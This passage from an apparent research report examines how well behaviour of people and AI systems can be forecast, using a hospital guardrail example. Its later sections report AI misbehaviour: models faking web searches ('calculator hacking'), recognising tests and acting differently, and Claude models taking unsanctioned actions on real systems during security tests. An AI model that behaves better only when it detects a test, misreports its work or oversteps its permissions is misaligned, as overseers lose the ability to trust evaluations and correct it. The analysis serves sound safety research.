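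Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, tested the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always answer J, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they deleted everything except the choices, it beat the specialised models on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions, although it did best with the full task text.

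The test with the misleading order is weaker evidence than it seems, because the choices came from people who had never seen that order. After reading a few dozen of a person's choices, a good predictor should conclude that the person isn't following it. The result with only the choices is more worrying for a guardrail. If the hospital tells its nurses that from tonight they must phone the pharmacist before giving any late dose, a predictor that relies mainly on past behavior will keep predicting that they act as they did before.

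Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* reports that Centaur's creators had not responded to its questions about the critique by publication. It also quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thinks the critique doesn't refute the wider research programme but does "shift the burden of proof".

Other researchers have since defended part of the approach. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller language models on Psych-101. They then hid the content of what participants saw and the feedback they received, but kept their choices. This removed about 76 percent of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance, so the models were using much more than participants' past choices.

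On held-out participants from familiar experiments, all fourteen models beat the best language model that lacked the extra training, but on eighteen new experiments only three did. This is partly because most of the fourteen were much smaller than that model, and larger models had a clear advantage on new experiments but almost none on familiar ones. Oh and Gobet consider such models trustworthy for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101 but unvalidated beyond them.

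*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on Centaur itself, using a new collection of data from 208,021 participants. Centaur's extra training improved its predictions of people by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had not trained on. The gain is modest, but a model that had only memorised its training experiments would not show it.

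The same paper compares ordinary language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The assistants were slightly worse at predicting people, and the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.16 standard deviations across four generations of Qwen models. A hospital that builds A from a commercial assistant may therefore start with a poorer model of its nurses than the assistant's general ability suggests.

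### One choice or a whole sequence

In most of these tests, Centaur predicts one choice, is given the person's actual choice, and then predicts the next. A guardrail that forecasts what a note will lead to over the next two weeks doesn't yet have the actual choices, so it has to base each later forecast on its own earlier ones.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with two slot machines to show how different the two tasks are. One machine pays out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and these odds swap after 50 rounds. Suppose a player chooses the first machine for 55 rounds and the second for the remaining 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first, missing only the switch, but it never switches when it plays the game itself.

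Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less clearly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. The choices in this test came from a standard mathematical model of learning, so the comparison with real people is indirect.

Namazova and colleagues also used human data from two other tasks. In a gambling game that was part of Centaur's training, people explored more when they had more rounds left, but Centaur did not reproduce this when it played on its own. Binz and colleagues reported in 2025 that Centaur's winnings and exploration in the same game were close to people's. The two teams compared different statistics, which may explain the disagreement. In a card-sorting task that Centaur had not trained on, a specialised model predicted and imitated people better than Centaur did.

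A predictor could be right about almost every night on the ward and still miss the night when a nurse stops checking with the evening nurse, which is the equivalent of the switch.

### Simulated individuals

Centaur learns about a person from their earlier choices in the same experiment. Another approach is to give a language model a detailed description of someone and ask it to answer as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with 1,052 American adults, who each filled in surveys and talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances. Park and colleagues withheld the answers to the tested questions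 from the model and removed questions that overlapped with the interview.

| Source of the prediction | Answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation with demographic facts, such as age and gender | 60.4% |
| Simulation with the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation with the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

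An earlier version of this study became known for reporting 85 percent, which was the simulations' accuracy divided by people's own consistency. By that measure, the best simulation in the table would score about 92 percent.

The last row shows that people changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks, so even a perfect record of what someone thinks today would often fail to predict their answers two weeks later.

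The simulations did much worse at predicting what people do with real money. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation with the interview and surveys was off by 0.29 on average, about the same as guessing the group's average choice every time (0.28). When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. The games are the more relevant test for a guardrail, which mainly needs to forecast actions.

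### Digital twins in new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. They built simulated copies, or "digital twins", of people who had answered more than 500 questions about themselves. Of these people, 1,784 took part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, from privacy preferences to willingness to share a news article. Here the researchers held out entire studies, many of which used unpublished material.

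They scored the twins in two ways. *Accuracy* measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.833. *Correlation* measures whether the twins of people who give higher answers also give higher answers.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
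| The question only | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The question and 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The question and everything the person had answered | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographic facts made almost no difference to accuracy, though it helped slightly to tell people apart. If answers follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.197 means that the twins of two randomly chosen people are in the right order about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

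The two studies are hard to compare because they scored answers differently. Some of the difference in their results is probably due to the questions, since Park and colleagues mostly predicted attitudes from other attitudes, while Peng and colleagues asked about unfamiliar material. The twins also showed a well-known effect of default options when Peng and colleagues used the classic experiment, but not when they used a new one. The model's training data may have included descriptions of the classic experiment and its expected result.

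Personal details helped even less to predict laboratory choices. In a 2026 study, Binz and colleagues gave language models each participant's age, nationality, education and, where available, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results. The effect on predictions of that person's choices ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations.

### A group's average and one person's action

A model can be bad at predicting individuals and still predict their average well. Suppose nurses skip the check with the evening nurse on 10 percent of night shifts, independently of one another. Over 400 shifts, a hospital that knows this rate can expect about 40 skipped checks, and the actual number will be between 28 and 52 about 95 percent of the time. But if nothing known in advance distinguishes the shifts, the best forecast for each one is a 10 percent chance of a skipped check. A model that always predicts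 "the nurse will check" is right on about 90 percent of shifts but misses every skipped check.

Chance differences between people cancel out in an average, which is why a rate is the easiest of the four forecasting tasks.

Prediction errors for groups can be small. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that forecasts how groups of Europeans answer survey questions. On held-out questions from types of survey it had trained on, about 4.5 percent of the answers it predicted for a group would have to move to another option to match the real distribution. Using the national figures for every group gave an error of 5.6 percent, and a statistical model based on demographics gave 5.1 percent. On new questions, two general-purpose Claude models had errors of 3.7 and 3.3 percent, lower than the specialised model's 4.7 percent.

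Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the forecasts share. The average answer of Peng and colleagues' twins typically differed from the real people's average by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error from asking only ten people. The twins' answers also varied too little in 154 of the 164 outcomes. This is a serious problem for a guardrail, because it often has to predict the actions of the nurse who does something unusual.

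Simulations can also exaggerate how much people respond to a change. Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments with real and simulated participants. The best simulations ranked the five effects almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.92, but typically made them about five times too large. A hospital that used such a simulation to choose among several wordings for a note might pick the right one but greatly overestimate how many errors that wording would prevent.

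### People who get used to an AI system

None of these experiments tested whether a model of people's earlier behaviour becomes less accurate as they get used to an AI system. The families in the Fragile Families Challenge did not react to the teams' forecasts. Centaur made its predictions after participants had finished their sessions, and the digital twins answered separately from the people they copied. The theory of forecasts that change behaviour gives good reason to expect a loss of accuracy on the ward, but these scores do not show how large it would be.

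One of Peng and colleagues' studies tested whether people choose what they watch or read online partly to influence what a platform later recommends to them. The twins were more likely to do this than the real people were. A guardrail with the same fault would overestimate how deliberately nurses adapt to it. However, the study compared answers to questions and did not track anyone's behaviour over time.

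A hospital could measure the effect directly by training A on the staff's behaviour in January, leaving it unchanged, and scoring its forecasts again in June on two similar wards. On one ward A would block actions, and on the other it would only keep a log that nobody sees. Accuracy would probably fall on both, because staff and habits change anyway. Any extra drop on the first ward would estimate how much people had adapted to A. This estimate would be rough with only two wards, since a new head nurse on one could produce the same difference.

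### Answers from a fixed list

Nearly all of these tests also fix the possible answers in advance. The organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge chose six of 1,617 variables as the outcomes to predict. Centaur's participants typically pressed one of a few keys, and the people in the other studies mostly picked an option or a point on a scale. Peng and colleagues had to leave three of their 164 outcomes out of the accuracy score because the answers had no fixed range.

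Participants in these experiments could not have done the equivalent of a nurse marking a dose with a green sticker. They also mostly worked alone, so a habit could not spread from one to another as the sticker did. These restrictions come more from the experiments than from the models, but a high score on a fixed list of options is no evidence that a model would have assigned the sticker a useful probability.

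Testing this would require recording A's forecasts and then letting people act freely. The results would also be harder to score. If A had predicted that busy nurses would "find some way of marking doses outside the chart", somebody would have to decide whether the green sticker made that forecast correct. For safety, that should depend on whether the forecast would have led the hospital to warn the agency nurse.

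## Experiments on predicting AI systems

An AI system is in some ways easier to study than a person, because researchers can run it thousands of times from the same starting point, copy it, retrain it and keep everything it writes. If A can predict any part of the ward well, it should be able to predict the AI system well.

### Predicting success instead of behaviour

Some researchers predict whether an AI system's result will be acceptable, rather than what the system will do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offers a framework for this, in which *validity* means any measure of how good a result is, such as correctness or safety. A validity predictor estimates the expected validity directly from the situation, without modelling the system's actions or their effects on the world.

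The paper illustrates the idea with six self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5 percent. One system's results depend only on how winding the road is, and another's only on how foggy it is, so a simple formula can predict either. Two others depend on both. The last two show no pattern that a simple formula can capture. The first two are more useful than the last two despite the equal averages, because passengers can know when not to use them.

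A system's predictability also depends on the predictor. The paper defines a system's unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any predictor of a certain type can reach with a given amount of data and computing power. Sometimes this error can't be zero. For example, if a system succeeds 70 percent of the time purely by chance, the best forecast is always 0.7, and its expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so developers have to aim for validity as well as predictability.

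The practical goal is to find a system's *validity envelope*, the conditions under which it works well enough and the forecasts are accurate enough. This is more modest than foreseeing every safety-relevant action. For example, a hospital might let the AI system book scans at any time but let it reorder the medication round only on fully staffed nights. But the hospital has to work out the envelope from past cases, so any harm that reviewers missed would count as a success.

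### Grading the forecasters

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Chan proposes testing how well developers can predict their own models' behaviour. In the main example, a developer asks a regulator for permission to release a model and submits its test results. The regulator prepares a wider set of tests of the same kind and describes them in detail to the developer, but doesn't let the developer run them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each test, and the regulator then runs the tests and grades the predictions. If the developer does little better than chance, the regulator could require more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release.

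As a baseline for the grade, Chan suggests a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size.

Chan is unsure whether the exercise is worthwhile. Running more tests may be simpler than predicting their results, and if nobody can predict them well, a regulator learns little from grading individual developers. Penalising developers more for underestimating a danger than for overestimating it would also encourage them to exaggerate. The developer forecasts tests from other tests, so a high score is good evidence about real use only if the model behaves the same way there as in tests.

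### Behaviour too rare to appear in tests

A test with a thousand queries will probably miss a behavior that occurs once in a million, but a popular AI system may process billions of queries a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) introduces a method for estimating the risk of such behaviors before release.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces an unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches. They found that −log *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink as a power of *n*, falling by the same proportion each time *n* grows tenfold.

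Suppose the hospital sends the AI system 1,000 typical staff requests and estimates, for each one, the chance that the reply advises skipping the pharmacist's signature. The chance is at least 10^−6 for the riskiest 1 percent of requests and at least 10^−4 for the riskiest 0.1 percent. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the group becomes ten times smaller. If this pattern continues, the hospital can use it to estimate the highest risk among more requests than it has tested.

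| Number of requests | Forecast for the riskiest request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

The hospital would probably have seen no bad advice in its test, yet it could expect some requests in real use to produce it fairly often. (Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest results instead of two.)

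A test of the method used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, rising to 86 percent when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the results.

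The researchers also asked a model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as seeking power, and varied the instructions that gave the model its role. Their forecast of the highest chance of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the research, highlights this result. The advantage was smaller when none of the tested instructions had made the model favour the misaligned answer, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. In those cases, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

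All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution shifts. They note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model's answers, and that people may start using a model for new purposes. Their method also requires someone to name the behaviour before testing for it, which the Good–Turing estimate doesn't. Neither method gives any warning if an AI system learns to split doses after the test.

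### One model predicting another

Jones and colleagues used a formula to make their forecasts. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested something closer to A's task, whether a language model can learn to forecast another model. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second character of its reply to a prompt would be, or whether it would choose the option that brings in more money. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same kind and number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Training used about 30,000 examples, and neither model could reason in writing before answering. The researchers also swapped the models' roles, and they tested both models on types of prompt left out of training.

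| Target | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Binder and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o more examples hardly improved its predictions of Llama. Its accuracy levelled off at 35.2 percent after about 10,000 examples. They conclude that each model has some access to facts about itself that another model cannot learn by observing its behaviour, and they call this *introspection*.

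In another experiment, they changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, without teaching it anything about the change. Its predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time. An outside predictor that had learned only the old behaviour would have had no way to adjust, and A is in the same position on the ward after every update to the AI system.

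These results may be only weak evidence against A, because a guardrail doesn't need to know the second character of a reply. Binder and colleagues also tested something closer to safety, whether Llama would change its answer if a user replied, "Are you sure?" Here Llama had no advantage in predicting itself. It was correct 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Giving in to a user's doubts may follow a general pattern that an outsider can learn from examples.

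The models also failed to predict features of their own longer replies, such as the main character of a story or whether a film review would be positive. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer. This may be because a model predicts itself by working out its reply internally, which may be feasible for one word but not for a whole story. Training models to predict themselves did not consistently improve their performance on most other tests of self-knowledge.

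Later researchers have questioned whether this is introspection. *Looking Inward* tested models that are now several generations old, and *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports a negative result for a different kind of self-knowledge. It also notes that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another model because the two differ, for example in training data. The dispute continued in 2026. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites research from that year on "emergent introspective awareness" alongside a self-described "reality check" by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel.

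The dispute matters less to the hospital than it may seem, because, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who wants to know what a model would do in a given situation can run it in that situation.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this on a large scale at OpenAI. They took users' ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A third model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about a tool. They used the share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast for the new model's real conversations, and ran the same checks on those conversations after its release.

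They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. They finalised the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The next table gives four of the 20 results, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
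|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The forecasts were in the right direction for hate and violent wrongdoing but in the wrong direction for harassment and emotional reliance, compared with GPT-5.2's actual rates.

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates was 0.91. Some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others, so forecasts that simply reused the previous model's rates would probably also correlate highly with the actual rates. Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is harder. In the 13 cases where a comparison was possible and the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92 percent). OpenAI's usual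 tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, did so 7 times (54 percent).

The strongest baseline was to assume that the rate of each kind of misbehaviour would stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than this baseline on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate overall. They were more accurate on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only 3 of the other 9. The method is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the last one, which is also when a wrong forecast is most dangerous.

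#### What the replays missed

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error to differences between the replay system and the live one, and estimate that without those differences their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An automated audit of replayed conversations would have found the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, but the same method badly underestimated its frequency in a later model.

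Differences of this kind are hard to avoid when an AI system acts as well as talks. If it edits a file, its next step depends on the edited file. But letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used the company's coding agent. At first, a model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

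Other developers do not go this far. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulations that screen customer-service agents before release. The simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration, but they used made-up responses for any tool that changes something, so they did not test the side effects. Side effects are most of what matters on the ward, and a replay there would need a simulated night nurse who reads the AI system's note and reacts to it. The experiments with digital twins give little reason to trust that a simulated nurse would react as a real one would.

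Williams and colleagues also tested forecasts based on unrepresentative conversations. When they replaced recent ChatGPT traffic with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts were still informative, but all the models were chatbots from one company, and a new ability could change behaviour much more than two years of changing user habits.

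Replays can also miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. They found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations, which under this assumption rules out new kinds that occur in more than about 0.003 percent of replies. On a ward with 10,000 actions a day, a misbehaviour slightly rarer than that could still happen about twice a week.

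All of these forecasts are rates, so they can help a developer decide whether to release a model, but not which replies a guardrail should block.

### When a system recognises a test

Forecasts from tests are reliable only if the system behaves in tests as it does in use. *Test awareness*, or evaluation awareness, is an AI system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different situations are by asking GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own earlier work. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of the records from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of those from real conversations.

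Suppose a system misbehaves 1 percent of the time when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99 percent of tests, testers will see it misbehave 0.01 percent of the time. If it also mistakes 5 percent of real situations for tests, it will misbehave 0.95 percent of the time in real use, 95 times the rate in tests. Running more tests of the same kind would make the testers more confident in their estimate without correcting it.

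Replaying real conversations greatly reduces this problem. On each of three measures of test awareness, the rate in replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. If the system in the example judged 14 percent of replays to be tests, the forecast would be 0.86 percent, close to the true rate. But most ordinary conversations give a model no opportunity to do serious harm. A replay therefore provides little evidence about a system that would misbehave only if it had real power, and the theorem on inferring an agent's choices from its behaviour has the same limitation. A test could offer the system such power, but it would probably look like a test.

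Developers now report test awareness in their *system cards*, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then rated whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. They found good evidence of this in 43 percent of the records from an automated audit, compared with 36, 35 and 32 percent for three earlier models.

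According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of test awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the forecast. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, but it may also behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had given them a real connection. If the models believed the instructions, they may have done things that they would have avoided outside a simulation.

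When a newer model does better in a test, the reason may be unclear. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested. Both explanations fit the results so far, but they lead to different forecasts of how the models will behave in real use.

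### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

This uncertainty matters when a developer has to decide whether a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout its models' behaviour is very unlikely. Part of the argument is that earlier Anthropic models show little sign of it. This is similar to forecasting that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one, which worked well at OpenAI for behaviour that changed little and less well for behaviour that changed a lot. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

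Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

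METR's reason for agreeing is similar to the argument about the robot arm in its cage, and it holds whether or not a model can detect that it is being tested. It becomes less reassuring as models grow more capable, and it depends on tests that reveal everything a model can do.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made the models safer or only better at those tests.

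Comparing forecasts with outcomes after release, as Williams and colleagues did, would expose such a difference for common and fairly mild misbehaviour. OpenAI could discover that it had underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21 because the behaviour was frequent enough to count and did limited harm each time. A developer that underestimated the chance of a catastrophe by the same factor might see no sign of the error in the outcomes until the catastrophe happened.

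## Tests of whether AI systems form new strategies and concepts

OpenAI could count cases of calculator hacking because its researchers had a description of it. The argument about missing concepts concerns behaviour that nobody has described, so it matters in practice only if targets produce such behaviour.

Whether a strategy is new depends on whose knowledge it is compared with. When the AI system on the ward first splits a dose, the strategy is new to the system. It is also new to the system's makers if none of them had thought of it, even if pharmacists have known about it for years. In that case, a pharmacist could have told the hospital about it, but nobody could have if it were new to everyone.

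### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The play area contained boxes, ramps and walls, and the agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers were scored the opposite way. The agents got no points for using the objects. They learned by playing against each other over hundreds of millions of games, and their strategies developed in six stages.

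| Games played | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| At first | Both | Seekers chase, hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to jump into the shelter |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
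| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building the shelter |

All six strategies were new to the agents, but only the last two were new to the designers, who had expected locking the ramps to be the final stage. Box surfing, or riding a box, works because the simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground, so a seeker that stands on a box and holds it moves the box too. The designers hadn't realised that their game allowed this. Some hiders also learned to leave the play area, shielding themselves with boxes.

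Before box surfing appeared, the agents had played more than 200 million games without a new kind of strategy. A Good–Turing estimate from those games would probably have put the chance of another one near zero, because the method assumes that the agents aren't learning. A scaled-down trial run wouldn't have helped much either, because training with much smaller batches of data never converged, and fewer stages of strategy appeared when the researchers varied the games less.

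However, the sequence was fairly repeatable. A predictor that had seen one full training run would have been well prepared for the next.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, use a definition of novelty that depends on what an observer can predict. Let L(*t*, *s*) be the expected error, on whatever the system produces at time *s*, of an observer that stopped learning at time *t*. The system is *open-ended* if it meets two conditions:

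- for any *t* and any later *s*, there is a still later time *s*\* with L(*t*, *s*\*) > L(*t*, *s*);
- for any *t* < *t′* < *s*, L(*t′*, *s*) < L(*t*, *s*).

The first condition means that a predictor that has stopped learning will always meet something later that it predicts less well. The second means that learning for longer always improves its predictions. Sheth and colleagues conclude that open-ended AI is necessarily unpredictable, but this follows from the definition and doesn't show that any real system is open-ended. The hide-and-seek agents probably weren't open-ended, since Baker and colleagues thought the number of possible strategies was limited and didn't expect a seventh strategy.

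Sheth and colleagues also argue that ordinary reinforcement learning is easier to forecast because the reward indicates what the system will try to do. In hide-and-seek, the designers could predict from the reward that seekers would try to find hiders, but not how they would do it.

### Concepts from AlphaZero's chess

Box surfing depended on a quirk of one simulator. Chess is a harder test of whether an AI system can form concepts that people lack, because people have studied the game for centuries. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It therefore formed all its chess concepts on its own, including many that people already had.

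Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people didn't have. They assumed that the network represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity, described by a vector *v*. For each concept, they solved

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that the concept's constraints hold

where ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Keeping this sum small makes most entries zero, which removes irrelevant information. The method uses AlphaZero's search through possible continuations as well as its network, so it can find concepts behind a plan of several moves.

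They then applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that another AI agent could learn and use to do better at a task. For the second, they compared the network's internal activity on AlphaZero's games with its activity on human games, and kept only concepts that contained something found in AlphaZero's games alone. The human games covered a wider range of positions, so greater variety in AlphaZero's games doesn't explain the difference.

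In one example, most players would capture with a rook and continue attacking on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions based on these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. Some of the improvement could be due to practice or, with so few players, to chance. Agreeing with AlphaZero on selected positions also doesn't prove that they became stronger players overall.

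The concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that broke the usual principles. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn early which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero has no such habits. The split dose also combines familiar ideas, since everyone on the ward already knows about small doses and signatures.

The study suggests that once somebody has found a concept, people can teach it to a predictor whose makers lacked it. But AlphaZero dates from 2017, so it had been playing for about six years before the grandmasters' lessons. The researchers also needed access to its network. With similar access to the AI system, the hospital might look for internal activity that familiar ward records never produce, and perhaps find a new concept before the system had used it often. Deciding whether the concept was dangerous would be harder than in chess, where the researchers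 could measure how well a plan worked.

### A mathematical answer that few expected

A chess idea missing from a collection of human games may still have occurred to some player. It is easier to tell whether a mathematical result is new to everyone, because mathematicians publish their proofs.

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices (tables of numbers) takes about *n*³ steps by the usual method. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of *n* that any method can approach. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method with an exponent of about 2.81, and by 2024 researchers had reduced this to about 2.371. ω can't be below 2 because the answer has *n*² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

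In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable for matrix multiplication. In November it published another proof that no method can do better. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, that is 500 million, or five for every entry in the answer.

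The AI had to do more than refine the method behind the earlier records, because mathematicians had already proved that even broad generalisations of that method could not get below about 2.31. The October proof uses a theory that Strassen had developed. The November proof assumes that a faster algorithm exists and uses it to compress networks that check whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating this would make the networks smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the faster algorithm cannot exist. The argument uses some old ingredients, such as sorting networks, but it relies on new tools, including a measure on certain mathematical objects that behaves like a distance.

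A forecaster who trusted expert opinion would have given most of the probability to 2. A forecaster who used an over-approximation, allowing every value that earlier proofs had left open, from 2 to about 2.371, would have been right without having any new idea. Popper's argument implies that nobody could have written out the proof before discovering it.

People have learned from the October proof. According to Maier, several mathematicians found their own proofs of its result. Shpilka (2026) published an explanation, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, less than four weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

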